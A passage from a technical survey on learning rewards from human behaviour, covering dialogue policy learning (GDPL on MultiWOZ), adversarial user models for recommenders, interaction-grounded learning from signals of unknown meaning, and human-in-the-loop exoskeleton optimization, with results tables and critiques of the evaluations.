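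| Simulation | Fully informed | BISIRL | Shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark | 5.03 | 4.84 | 7.59 |
| StarCraft II | 19.01 | 18.87 | 18.94 |
| Crosswalk | −20.22 | −21.09 | −54.20 |
| Network security | −16.96 | −17.38 | −21.68 |

BISIRL performs within 5% of the fully informed method in every test. The assumption that the helper and its partner share a goal works in StarCraft II, where it is true, but fails badly in the crosswalk task.

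In the landmark result, the shared-goal method surprisingly scores higher than the one with full information. Another baseline, which learns from demonstrations without interacting, even reaches 13.09. This happens because Mao and colleagues compute both players' policies from the learned rewards before scoring them. A method that gets the adversary's goal wrong can then score well against its own weak imitation of the adversary, so a high score doesn't prove that the learner would do well against the real adversary.

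## Alternating methods applied to dialogue and recommendation data

Most of the learners described so far observed simulated people. Dialogue and recommendation researchers have large records of what real people said and clicked, and some have inferred rewards from these records. Those researchers still train new policies with simulated users, because a record doesn't show how someone would have replied to a sentence that the original system never produced.

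### How Guided Dialog Policy Learning takes turns

MultiWOZ (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) is a collection of 10,438 typed conversations about hotels, trains, restaurants and other services in Cambridge. Crowd workers played both parts. The "tourist" received a written task, such as finding a four-star hotel with free wifi and booking it for three people, and the "clerk" looked up the answers in a database.

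Takanobu, Zhu and Huang (2019), in *Guided Dialog Policy Learning*, used these conversations to train a dialogue policy, the part of a system that decides what to do next. Their method, GDPL, works with *dialogue acts*, which are short codes such as "restaurant, inform, food, Italian". Other software produces the wording. The state contains the user's latest act, the system's previous act, the user's requirements so far and the number of matching database entries.

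The policy first learns to copy the clerks. Each round then has three steps:

1. The policy holds conversations with a simulated user.
2. A neural network called the *reward estimator*, $f_\omega(s,a)$, learns to score the clerks' actions above the policy's.
3. The policy trains on the new scores by reinforcement learning.

In the second step, the estimator's parameters $\omega$ change to increase

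$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[f_\omega(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f_\omega(s,a)],$$

the average score of the human conversations minus that of the policy's conversations. In the third step, the policy receives $f_\omega(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$ for each turn. The second term is a bonus for less predictable actions, which comes from maximum entropy IRL. (The neural-network version of the Interactive System Optimizer also used an adversarial method of this family.)

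Suppose that in some situation the clerks offer a booking 20% of the time and the policy offers one 5% of the time. The estimator raises the score for offering, so the policy offers more often. If the policy overshoots to 40%, the estimator lowers the score. Once the policy matches the clerks in every situation, the objective is zero whatever the scores are. The estimator therefore keeps correcting the policy towards the clerks' behaviour, and its final scores don't necessarily describe what anyone wants.

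GDPL also uses the same human conversations in every round, whereas ISO's logs change. GDPL collects new behaviour only from its own policy and the simulator.

### The inferred reward is the clerk's

GDPL's estimator scores the system's actions, which were performed by clerks in MultiWOZ, although Takanobu and colleagues describe it as inferring the user's goal. Unlike ISO, GDPL treats the system as the actor both when inferring the reward and when optimizing for it.

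The estimator's input includes the user's requests, so it can learn that a good clerk answers a request for a phone number with a phone number. But it has no independent evidence of whether the user was pleased, so if the clerks had a habit that annoyed the tourists, GDPL would learn to reward it. Several workers could also contribute to one conversation, so the "clerk" whose reward GDPL infers isn't always one person.

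Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, had already objected to this use of human operators because there is no reason to suppose they act optimally. Inferring the tourists' reward instead would also have been problematic, because researchers had assigned the tourists their goals.

Takanobu and colleagues write that their approach needs no human supervision during training. It needs a good deal beforehand:

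- a list of services, their attributes and the possible dialogue acts;
- human labels for the dialogue acts in the corpus;
- a program that tracks the state of the conversation;
- a database of hotels, trains and so on;
- a simulated user, with goals drawn from the corpus.

The main simulated user follows hand-written rules, which Takanobu and colleagues admit take careful design and don't generalize well. Writing such rules also requires already knowing a lot about how people book hotels.

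### Results with simulated users

A conversation counts as successful if the system gives all the requested information and every booking meets the user's requirements. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Policy | Reward | Rule-based user | Neural user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP-MBCM | hand-made | 28.9 | – |
| ACER | hand-made | 50.8 | 18.6 |
| PPO | hand-made | 59.1 | 18.3 |
| ALDM | learned, given at the end | 61.2 | 16.4 |
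| GDPL | learned, given every turn | 86.5 | 19.7 |

PPO is the most useful baseline because it uses the same policy and training method as GDPL, but with a hand-made reward of 80 for success, −40 for failure and −1 per turn. The ISO papers lack this comparison with a hand-made objective. GDPL's learned reward led to a success rate 27 points higher than PPO's. Part of this advantage comes from the timing of the rewards, since success fell to 76.4% when Takanobu and colleagues added up the learned rewards and gave the total only at the end of a conversation.

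With the neural simulated user, which often gave unreasonable replies, GDPL's lead almost disappeared. Its advantage may therefore depend on having a well-designed simulator.

GDPL also had a higher success rate than the human conversations, 75.0% of which succeeded, but this comparison is unfair to the clerks because the human tourists sometimes seem to have forgotten to ask for something on their list. The clerks met 95.3% of the booking requirements, compared with GDPL's 83.9%.

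In the human evaluation, crowd workers compared pairs of conversations with the rule-based user, one from GDPL and one from a baseline. Three judges read each pair, with 100 pairs for each of the three baselines. The majority rated GDPL better than PPO on task success in 59 pairs and worse in 10, with 31 draws. Judges also preferred GDPL to ACER and ALDM. However, they did not use the system themselves, so they were rating how well it served a simulated tourist.

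### What the alternation contributes

Later experiments suggest that much of GDPL's success doesn't require alternation. Shimoyama, Morimura and colleagues (2023), in *Why Guided Dialog Policy Learning performs well?*, found that one effect of alternation is to stop the system from repeating itself. If the estimator only learned to give high scores to the clerks' actions, a policy could keep collecting the same score by repeating one of them. At 1 point per turn and a discount factor of 0.99, a seven-turn conversation earns about 6.8, while repeating an action until the 40-turn limit earns about 33. In GDPL, the repeated action soon becomes more common in the policy's conversations than in the clerks', so its score drops.

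Shimoyama and colleagues replaced this correction with a penalty for repetition. They learned a reward from the human conversations, kept it fixed, and subtracted 30,000 points for any repeated combination of state and action. Their policy succeeded more often than GDPL. GDPL's performance fell after the tenth of 50 training periods because it increasingly told users that nothing was available, which makes the rule-based user end the conversation. The new method also learned its reward differently, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

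In *Rethinking Supervised Learning and Reinforcement Learning in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2020), Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke, three of the researchers behind ISO, questioned whether reinforcement learning was needed at all. They trained policies only to predict the clerks' next actions. A policy with a separate output layer for each action succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 81.7% for GDPL in the same tests. GDPL's own network reached only 57.2% when trained by prediction alone, so the alternation did improve the policy it started from. But a better network helped more, and training it didn't require a simulated user.

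The alternation also needs plenty of human conversations. With a tenth of the data, GDPL's success rate fell from 31.7% after copying to 21.2% after the alternating rounds. Human judges didn't clearly favour either approach. In comparisons of 100 pairs each, they preferred GDPL to the 86.3% policy by 50 to 42 but preferred another prediction-only policy to GDPL by 50 to 44, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

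Instead of alternating, a system can learn the reward first and then train the policy on it. In *Guided Dialogue Policy Learning without Adversarial Learning in the Loop*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a reward estimator to distinguish human states and actions from artificial ones produced by a temporary generator. Their best policy succeeded in 98.5% of simulated conversations, compared with 87.0% for the same method with a hand-made reward. Their final reward was the sum of the learned score and the hand-made one, so the result shows that a learned reward is a useful addition to a hand-made one, but not that it can replace it.

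### From dialogue acts to whole conversations

In these tests, the policy and the simulated user exchanged dialogue acts, which leave no room for misunderstanding. Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, put GDPL into a complete system that had to read and write sentences. It succeeded in 54.1% of simulated conversations, compared with 80.9% for a hand-written policy with the same language software. On tasks involving three services, the success rates were 21% and 69%.

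They also had 100 crowd workers talk to each of five systems, not including GDPL. The hand-written policy's success rate fell to 62%, and another system's dropped from 40.4% to 14%. Success with a simulated user is evidently a poor estimate of success with people, even if it gives some idea of which systems are better.

Dialogue researchers have continued to write rewards by hand. *Multi-Agent Task-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning with Role-Aware Reward Decomposition* (2020), a follow-up led by Takanobu, trains a user and a system together, with a hand-written reward for each and a third that they share. *Bridging Reasoning and Action* (2026) uses language models to infer what the user needs, but still trains its policy on almost the same reward formula as GDPL's baselines, with a bonus for success, a penalty for failure and −1 per turn.

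### A reward and a user model for recommendation

A recommender's log records the user's own choices, so the reward inferred from it can be the user's own. In *Generative Adversarial User Model for Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendation System*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) consider a site that shows a page of items, of which the user clicks one or none. The state $s$ summarizes the user's past clicks, and $r(s,a)$ is the user's satisfaction from choosing item $a$. The reward depends on past clicks because people can develop a taste for something or get bored with it.

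Their method fits two functions together. The user model $\phi$ predicts choices, and the reward $r_\theta$ explains them:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \left( \mathbb{E}_\phi\Big[\sum_t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \frac{R(\phi)}{\eta} \right) - \sum_t r_\theta(s_t,a_t^{\text{true}}).$$

The user model is trained to make choices with a high reward, while the term $R(\phi)$ discourages overly predictable choices. The reward is trained against the user model, to give the real clicks $a_t^{\text{true}}$ a higher value than the model's choices. Training can alternate between the two, as in GDPL.

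But if $R$ is negative entropy, alternation is unnecessary. The best user model is then a Boltzmann-rational user choosing among the items on the page, with $\eta$ in the role of $\beta$ and the immediate reward in place of the long-term value. Chen and colleagues prove that the problem reduces to finding the reward that makes the logged clicks most probable. They usually chose this $R$, so most of their "adversarial" models don't need adversarial training. They also tried a different $R$, which does require alternation, on Yelp reviews. It improved first-guess accuracy in all three splits of the data, by 0.4 to 6 percentage points.

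In this model, users pick what they like on the current page, and only the recommender plans ahead. This makes an old ambiguity more serious, because users' choices depend only on the difference between the articles' rewards, while the recommender's plan also depends on how large those rewards are. If sports readers and politics readers both split 73% to 27% between the two articles they see, rewards of 1 and 0 fit both groups, but so do 1 and 0 for sports readers and 11 and 10 for politics readers. With the second set of rewards, a recommender that plans ahead would steer everyone toward becoming a politics reader.

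Clicks alone can't resolve this ambiguity, but the designer can resolve it by assuming that ignoring a page has the same value for every user at all times. This is one of two options in the paper. The other lets the value vary with the user's history, which leaves the ambiguity unresolved.

### One pass from clicks to recommendations

After fitting the user model and the reward, Chen and colleagues train a recommendation policy on simulated clicks. The main difficulty is the number of possible pages, since there are about 8 trillion ways to choose 5 items from 1,000. Their policy picks the items one at a time. A separate network for each position estimates the long-term value of the best page that can be completed from the items chosen so far. This takes about 5,000 evaluations per page.

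The method runs each stage once and doesn't refit the reward to new data from the policy. In one experiment the policy keeps learning from new simulated users, but the reward stays fixed. The method is therefore closer to inferring once and optimizing once than to ISO's rounds.

Chen and colleagues tested the user model on six data sets. The table shows the percentage of the time that the first prediction was the item the user chose. It compares the better of two versions of the model with the best baseline.

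| Data | User model | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 67.4 ± 0.5 | 66.7 ± 1.1 |
| Last.fm (songs) | 24.1 ± 0.8 | 21.4 ± 0.5 |
| Yelp (businesses) | 73.0 ± 0.2 | 73.2 ± 1.8 |
| Taobao (shopping) | 35.9 ± 0.6 | 35.7 ± 0.4 |
| YooChoose (shopping) | 52.9 ± 0.7 | 61.3 ± 0.3 |
| Ant Financial (news) | 42.1 ± 0.2 | 41.9 ± 0.1 |

On this measure, the model has a clear lead only on Last.fm and clearly loses on YooChoose, although the paper calls it significantly better than the baselines.

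The public data sets don't record what else the user could have chosen, so Chen and colleagues had to assume the alternatives. For films, they assumed the user chose from up to 40 released at about the same time, and for Yelp, from the nearest businesses. They treated a rating as a sign that the person had picked that film over the others. They also supplied the item features, including film descriptions that they compressed from 722 numbers to 10. For the news articles, they used the platform's existing 20-number summaries.

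The recommendation policy was tested only on the news data. With five articles per page, it achieved an average reward of 25.36 and a click rate of 0.77, practically the same as the 25.15 and 0.78 achieved by the same kind of policy trained on a hand-made reward of +1 for a click and −1 for none. With the other page size tested, the inferred reward did somewhat better, with 24.05 and 0.74 against 22.17 and 0.68. The inferred reward may help a little, but most of the improvement over simpler recommenders came from having a user model to train on.

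### Judging a recommender in a simulator fitted to logs

These rewards and clicks were all simulated, because Chen and colleagues couldn't run an online experiment. They fitted a second user model to data from 1,000 held-out users and used that model as the test environment. This prevents a policy from scoring well by memorizing individual users, but it doesn't protect against mistakes that both models make.

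Suppose a news site has always shown political stories only to enthusiasts, who make up a fifth of its readers and click on them 60% of the time. Everyone else would click 10% of the time. If the click histories don't reveal who the enthusiasts are, a model fitted to any group of readers will predict 60% for everyone. A simulator that uses this model will give a policy of showing politics to all readers a click rate of 60%, although the real rate would be 20%. It will therefore rank that policy above showing a story that 30% of all readers would click on, even though the second story would get more clicks. Splitting the users at random doesn't help, because the same editorial habit shaped both halves of the data.

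The second model also supplied the reward for the test, and was apparently the same kind of model as the first. This favours policies trained on that kind of model over those based on the baselines. *MBCAL* (2019) guards against this by giving the simulator a different architecture from the recommender's, so the recommender can't "hack" it as easily. It also reports the simulator's macro-F1 scores for classifying users' behaviour, which range from 0.51 to 0.92 (1 is perfect).

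Another remedy is to correct the bias in the logs. *State Encoders in Reinforcement Learning for Recommendation* (2022) uses a simulator called SOFA, which gives each rating a weight inversely proportional to its chance of appearing in the data. If the news site had shown politics to one in 50 of its other readers, each of those readers' ratings would count 50 times, and the estimate would be correct on average. This wouldn't work if the site had never shown them politics, because there would be no ratings to reweight. According to *Synthetic Data-Based Simulators for Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey, simulators often ignore this bias.

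*Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019) alternates between training the simulator and training the recommendation policy. It gives more weight to logged sessions that the current policy would have been likely to produce, so the simulator can be most accurate on the kinds of sessions that policy creates. These weights multiply over a session. If the current policy is twice as likely as the one that generated the logs to make each of ten recommendations, the session gets a weight of 1,024, so the method has to limit the weights. It also reuses the same logs in every round, so it can't learn how people react to recommendations they never received.

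### Live users and newer methods

The clearest live example predates both GDPL and the adversarial user model. In 2016, Su and colleagues trained a reward model and a dialogue policy together on a telephone service for finding restaurants in Cambridge. After each call, the reward model estimated whether the caller had succeeded. If its estimate was uncertain, the system asked the caller and used the answer to update the reward model. The policy then learned from the result before the next call. Su and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the number of ratings they needed and lessened the effect of unreliable ones.

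Their system learned from new callers throughout, as ISO is meant to. But it relied on direct answers about success, and the designers had fixed the rest of the reward at 20 points for success and −1 per turn. The system only had to learn one yes-or-no judgement about each call, which is much easier than inferring a whole reward function from behaviour.

Recent work on recommendation still learns rewards from records. In *Beyond Static LLM Policies* (2025), a discriminator learns to distinguish a recommendation policy from an expert one, and the policy is rewarded when the discriminator classifies its output as the expert's. As with GDPL, the reward measures resemblance to the expert, which isn't necessarily what users want. *GraphRAG-IRL* (2026) instead infers a reward from users' histories and combines it with a language model's judgement of each item. It cites Chen and colleagues' model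 as a forerunner. The system is tested on picking the one item a user went on to like from a set of randomly chosen alternatives. This measures how well the reward predicts choices people made under the old recommender, but not how they would respond to a new one.

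## Methods that start without the meaning of feedback or the effects of the system

In the methods described so far, the designer knows how to interpret the user's behaviour, for example that a click is a choice or that accepting a payment shows a preference. The designer usually also knows the transition function, which describes how the system affects the user. Interaction-grounded learning does not require knowing what the behaviour means, and simultaneous forward and inverse optimization does not require knowing the system's effects, but both need other assumptions.

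### Signals with no known meaning

Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, study a learner that sees people's reactions but doesn't know what they mean. One of their examples is a smart speaker whose owner has a personal way of showing pleasure or annoyance. Suppose the owner sometimes hums after a response and sometimes taps the table. Each round then has four parts:

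- The *context* $x$ is what the learner observes first, here the owner's request.
- The *action* $a$ is the learner's response, chosen from $K$ options.
- The *feedback* $y$ is what the learner observes next, here a recording of the hum or the tap.
- The *hidden reward* $r$ is 1 if the owner is satisfied and 0 otherwise. The learner never sees it.

Ordinary IRL doesn't fit this problem because the owner isn't demonstrating how a speaker should behave. The learner acts and the owner only reacts.

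The learner trains two functions together. A *decoder* $\psi(y)$ turns feedback into an estimated reward between 0 and 1, and a policy $\pi$ chooses responses. Maximizing the average decoded reward $V(\pi,\psi)$ would be useless, because a decoder that gives every sound a 1 would get a perfect score. Xie and colleagues therefore subtract the decoded reward of a policy that they know to be bad, such as choosing at random:

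$$V(\pi,\psi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}},\psi).$$

A decoder that gives every sound a 1 now scores 0.

This objective works if the feedback is *conditionally independent* of the context and the action given the reward. In the example, a satisfied owner makes the same kinds of sound whether the speaker has just played the right song or given the right weather forecast. Let $\psi_1$ be the average decoded reward when the owner is satisfied and $\psi_0$ the average when the owner isn't. A policy that satisfies the owner with probability $V(\pi)$ has a decoded reward of $V(\pi)\psi_1 + (1-V(\pi))\psi_0$. Conditional independence makes $\psi_1$ and $\psi_0$ the same for every policy, so the objective equals

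$$\left(V(\pi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\right)\left(\psi_1 - \psi_0\right).$$

The first factor is the policy's true advantage over the bad policy, which the learner can't observe directly. As long as the decoder gives satisfied reactions a higher average score than other reactions, a higher objective means a better policy.

### Telling good from bad

The product is also positive when both factors are negative. The decoder then scores annoyance as pleasure, and the policy does worse than the bad policy. The feedback alone can't rule this out. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) explains that every environment has a counterpart in which success and failure are swapped but the learner observes exactly the same signals.

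The 2021 method breaks the tie between the two solutions by assuming that random actions usually fail. The table gives the objective for each solution when every request has at least one satisfying and one unsatisfying response and the decoder can separate the two sounds perfectly.

| Share of responses that satisfy the owner | Correct decoder, best policy | Swapped decoder, worst policy |
|---|---|---|
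| 1 in 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 in 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

If one response in ten is right, the learner easily picks the correct solution. If half are right, it can't choose between the correct solution and the wrong one. If three quarters are right, it picks the wrong one and learns to annoy the owner every time.

The designer therefore doesn't need to know what a hum means, but does need to know that random responses mostly fail and that the owner's sounds depend only on satisfaction. The first condition is often easy to check. It holds for a speaker with thousands of possible songs, but may not hold for a recommender whose items are all fairly good.

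Training can get stuck at the swapped solution even when random actions usually fail. This happened easily in Xie and colleagues' 2021 experiments, so they restarted training until the objective passed a threshold. They also reversed the decoder whenever it classified more than half of the reactions to random actions as good.

### Learning digits from pictures of digits

In the main experiment, the context is a picture of a handwritten digit and the action is one of ten guesses. The feedback is another picture, a handwritten 1 if the guess is right and a 0 if it is wrong. The learner is not given the meaning of either picture.

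After 60,000 random guesses, the learned policy recognized 82.2% of digits, averaged over 16 trials. A learner given the true reward for each guess reached 85.6%, and one given the correct digit every time reached 90.6%. Hiding the reward therefore lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points, while the first two results each varied by more than 4 points between trials.

Sorting the feedback pictures into two groups would also have solved this task, since a 1 looks different from a 0. Xie and colleagues prove that such sorting can't work in general. They consider ten environments, each with a different digit that means success. After a failure, the learner sees one of the other nine digits at random. Random guesses succeed a tenth of the time, so every digit appears equally often in all ten environments, and the pictures alone aren't enough to identify the one that means success. The joint method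 can identify it because only that digit becomes more common as the guesses improve.

Xie and colleagues also describe a version that learns while in use. It takes one random action, refits the decoder and the policy to all the random actions so far, and then follows the policy for gradually longer stretches between random actions. The total loss from having to learn grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ actions, so halving the average loss per action takes about eight times as many actions.

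The random actions also avoid a problem with the Interactive System Optimizer, which never learns about a page if no user visits it. But users have to put up with these actions, and in the digit experiment the learner began with 4,000 random guesses, about 3,600 of which would have been wrong.

### Feedback that also reflects the action

Conditional independence fails if the recording also picks up the speaker's own voice. In an example from the 2022 paper, contexts and actions are numbers from 1 to 10, and an action is right if it matches the context. The feedback is the action's number, plus 1 if the action is right, with 10 and 11 wrapping round to 0 and 1.

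A perfect policy then produces all ten feedback values equally often, and so does a random one, so the objective for the perfect policy is 0 with any decoder. A policy that always picks 1 does better. It gets a feedback value of 1 in 90% of rounds, compared with 10% for the random policy. With a decoder that treats 1 as praise, this useless policy scores 0.8. (The paper instead uses a decoder that treats 2 as praise and reports a score of 0.9. Under its own definitions that decoder scores 0, but the conclusion still holds.)

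The remedy is to treat each action separately. Among rounds with the same action, the reward is the only link between the context and the feedback. Xie and colleagues train one function to predict the reward from the context and another to decode it from the feedback, choosing the pair whose outputs vary together most strongly. Swapping high and low reward in both functions leaves the strength of this relationship unchanged, so the designer again needs to know which label means high reward. Random actions are enough to determine this if no action is right in more than half of all contexts.

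Xie and colleagues tested this with simulated brain scans based on real recordings. A simulated person imagined the number 7, 8 or 9, the learner displayed a guess, and the scan mixed the person's perception of the guess with their judgement of whether it matched. The original method stayed at chance, about 33%. The new method reached 89% with 1% noise in the feedback and 64% with 10% noise.

It needs a lot of data, though. On 271 classification problems where the feedback contained both the action and the reward, its average accuracy was 35.7%, compared with 58.0% for a learner that knew which part was the reward. On the 83 largest problems, the two accuracies were closer, at 50.1% and 58.4%.

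### Feedback that depends on the person

People react differently to the same outcome. In *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) let the feedback depend on the user, but assume that each user shows satisfaction in the same way for all content.

Their learner tries to predict which item it showed from the user's reaction. Suppose a site shows a reader one of five articles at random, and the reader likes only one of the five. Before the reaction, each article has a 20% probability of being the one shown. If the reader reacts with pleasure, the probability rises to 100% for the article they like. If they react with displeasure, it rises to 25% for each of the other four. The reaction can help with this prediction only because it carries information about the reward.

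The rule is to infer a reward whenever the reaction more than doubles the probability of the item shown. If random items fail more than half the time, a reaction to a failure can't raise the probability that much. In the example, only the reaction of pleasure raises it above the threshold of 40%.

Maghakian and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation with 100 users and 100 words. Half the users gave every word the opposite meaning to the other half. The method separated both the users and the words into the correct groups.

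On real recommenders, people ignore most items, so strong dislike is as rare as strong liking, and the rule can't distinguish them. With production data, the learner sometimes maximized signals that were obviously negative. Maghakian and colleagues therefore added a third state for dissatisfaction, which requires the designer to name at least one signal that is definitely negative. In a simulation based on Facebook news posts, they used the "angry" reaction. The method then needs some of the knowledge it was meant to do without.

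They then used data from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users. The table compares the learned policies with the site's existing policy, which optimized a hand-made combination of signals. A value of 1 means no change, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three states | 1.067 (0.999–1.152) | 1.029 (0.985–1.054) | 1.072 (0.751–1.274) |
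| Two states | 1.005 (0.926–1.091) | 0.949 (0.914–0.988) | 1.337 (1.141–1.557) |

The two-state version raised dislikes by about a third. The data show only that the three-state version did about as well as the hand-made reward. According to the paper's discussion it did better, but all three of its intervals include 1. Matching the hand-made reward is still useful, because designers don't have to combine the signals by trial and error. In a separate comparison, the three-state version got slightly more clicks than a policy trained only to maximize clicks, and far fewer dislikes.

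The assumption that each person reacts in the same way to all content remains doubtful. It fails, for example, for the music listeners in Cen and colleagues' survey who ignore some of the things they like.

*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gave the first guarantees for personal feedback. It replaced the sharp threshold with a gradual one, so a small error in the predicted probability can't flip the inferred reward from 0 to 1. The resulting estimate never exceeds the true reward and equals it for the best action. As in the 2021 method, the total loss grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$.

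In their version of the digit experiment, a correct guess produces a picture of the next digit and a wrong one produces a picture of the previous digit. A picture of a 4 therefore means the guess was correct if the original digit was a 3, but wrong if it was a 5. The policy reached 90.3% accuracy, compared with 89.4% when it used the sharp threshold, a difference well within the variation between runs.

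Zhang and colleagues also trained a learner to choose the best of five chatbot answers. It learned from written reactions by another language model playing a satisfied or dissatisfied user, and it improved without seeing any ratings. But the learner was built on a pretrained language model, which had presumably already learned what thanks and complaints look like, so the digit experiment is a better test of learning without knowing what signals mean.

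### Feedback at the end of a conversation

All these versions treat each action as a separate problem. But an assistant may ask several questions before it makes a booking, and the user may react only to the final result. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to such sequences. The learner doesn't know the transition function either, so it first learns how to reach each possible final state. It then tries random actions there to train the decoder, and uses the decoded rewards to improve the whole sequence.

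Some final states are equally good or bad whatever the learner does, which creates a new difficulty. If an assistant can only answer "I don't know", the user's reaction carries no information about which action the assistant took, so the method can't infer a reward from it. The designer has to supply the value of such states so that the learner can decide whether to avoid them. Zhang and colleagues suggest a value of 0 for failures of this kind.

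In a small simulated problem with three steps, the average reward approached 0.7 after 40,000 episodes, and the best possible was 0.729. In two-step booking dialogues, which combined real dialogue data with wrong answers written by a language model, the learner reached 0.95 out of 1. The theoretical loss grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, faster than in the single-step case, because the learner must also learn how to reach the final states.

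Other recent work assumes more prior knowledge about the signal. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) proves results for feedback in words but assumes a reliable way to verify it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) uses signals such as copying a chatbot's answer. It assumes that copying shows approval, and accounts for users who like an answer without copying it.

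### Learning what a device does to its wearer

The settings of an assistive device, such as a powered exoskeleton for walking, affect each wearer differently. An engineer can change a motor's timing but can't predict how much energy a particular wearer will then use. The engineer also doesn't know the wearer's priorities, since one person may want to save energy and another to walk faster.

Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, learn both relationships at once. The *forward model* predicts the measured outcomes $\phi$ of a setting $\tau$, and the *inverse model* estimates the wearer's reward for those outcomes:

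$$\tau \;\rightarrow\; \phi = f(\tau) \;\rightarrow\; r(\phi).$$

One query goes as follows:

1. The wearer tries a new setting.
2. Sensors measure the outcomes.
3. The wearer says whether the new setting is better or worse than the previous one.
4. The algorithm updates the forward model with the setting and its outcomes.
5. It updates the inverse model with the two sets of outcomes and the wearer's preference.
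6. It chooses the next setting.

Each trial provides one comparison, because the algorithm reuses the outcomes of the previous trial. These comparisons are explicit judgements, so the method needs more from its users than one that learns from clicks. The meaning of a comparison is known in advance, unlike that of the feedback in interaction-grounded learning.

The forward model predicts the outcomes of an untested setting from the outcomes of similar settings. It also estimates how much of its uncertainty more trials could remove and how much is measurement noise. The inverse model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. It treats the wearer's choice between two outcomes as Boltzmann-rational.

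While learning, the algorithm chooses settings for the information they provide, so the wearer may have to try many poor ones. At the end, it picks the setting with the highest expected reward under the two models, without further trials. The algorithm therefore alternates between trying a setting and updating the models, and optimizes the system for the user only once.

### Choosing a query when both models are uncertain

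A common way to choose a comparison is by *mutual information*, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward. Suppose two theories about a wearer's reward are equally likely. If the wearer has a 90% chance of preferring the new setting under one theory and a 10% chance under the other, the answer provides about 0.53 bits of information. If the chance is 50% under both, the answer is just as hard to predict but provides no information about the reward.

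This calculation relies on the forward model to predict the new setting's outcomes. If the model is wrong, the wearer may experience something quite different, and the comparison may reveal little. Trying settings only to improve the forward model would also be wasteful, because many of them would be irrelevant to the wearer's preferences.

Park and Collins's rule, Boundary Lookahead, takes both models into account. It first selects 32 target settings for which the wearer's preference is still unclear and more trials could improve the predicted outcomes. For each candidate, it then works out how both models would change if the wearer preferred the candidate and if they didn't. The candidate's score is

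$$U_{\text{now}} - \mathbb{E}\left[U_{\text{after}}\right],$$

where $U$ is the average mutual information that remains across the targets. The algorithm tries the candidate with the highest score. A candidate can score well because the comparison itself is informative, or because its measured outcomes will make later comparisons easier to plan. The algorithm measures uncertainty across many targets so that it favours trials that also teach it about other settings.

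To save time, it assumes that each candidate will have exactly the outcomes the forward model predicts. Choosing a query then takes 1.15 seconds, compared with 0.78 seconds for the mutual-information rule, which is negligible next to a trial of about two minutes.

### Results with 30 simulated wearers

Park and Collins tested the method on 30 simulated people, each with a randomly generated body response and reward. The device had eight controls and the sensors measured eight outcomes. The simulation included errors in carrying out the settings, measuring the outcomes and judging them. The table shows how many queries each rule needed before the inverse model mispredicted only 10% of preferences between new pairs of outcomes.

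| Way of choosing queries | Queries | Time at 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 958 | 31.9 hours |
| Mutual information | 563 | 18.8 hours |
| Boundary Lookahead | 413 | 13.8 hours |

Nearly 14 hours is still a lot to ask of one person. But many of the test pairs differed very little in reward, and a wearer may not care much about errors on those pairs. When Park and Collins left out pairs that differed by less than 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, Boundary Lookahead needed only about 50 queries, or less than two hours.

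With more outcomes to learn about, the mutual-information rule lost its advantage and eventually needed more queries than random choice, while Boundary Lookahead kept its advantage. The mutual-information rule also led to a less accurate forward model.

However, Boundary Lookahead didn't clearly help find a single best setting, since the mutual-information rule did about as well after 1,000 queries. Boundary Lookahead did best when Park and Collins restricted four of the eight controls to particular ranges and chose again using the same models. They repeated this for 210 sets of restrictions without new trials. The extra knowledge is therefore most useful if the device's limits may change later.

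People move differently as they get used to a device. In one test, the simulated body's response shifted gradually, with 95% of the change complete by query 200. The algorithm gave recent trials more weight and learned from the data how quickly to discount older ones. Its later predictions were better than those of a model that weighted all trials equally, and almost as good as those of one that knew the true rate of change. The improvement was modest because measurement noise limited all three. Only the body's response changed, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the wearer's preferences changed too.

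**Missing features.** The designer must still choose what to measure. When Park and Collins removed outcomes that affected the simulated reward, errors rose sharply, while adding irrelevant outcomes did only modest harm. If a wearer dislikes the motor's noise and nobody measures noise, more queries won't solve the problem. Park and Collins advise keeping any outcome that could plausibly matter, but not adding measurements indiscriminately.

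The method assumes that similar settings have similar outcomes and that the wearer likes similar outcomes about equally. It relies on this smoothness instead of knowledge of how the device affects its wearer. Park and Collins also tried three other families of simulated people, some with less smooth responses. After 1,000 queries, the preference error was between 6.4% and 7.7% in all four families. None of the families included a sudden threshold, such as a strap that starts to hurt at a certain pressure. The method has not yet been tested on real people, for whom there are no known true rewards to check the result against.

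## Language models trained on their users' reactions

Park and Collins's method asks the wearer for a judgement after every trial. Chatbot users rarely rate an answer, but they react in other ways. They press a heart button, keep or delete the code they get, or write back to complain. A developer can train a language model on these reactions in a loop:

1. People react to the model's answers.
2. A reward model, usually a second language model, learns to predict the reactions.
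3. Reinforcement learning trains the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.
4. The new answers draw new reactions.

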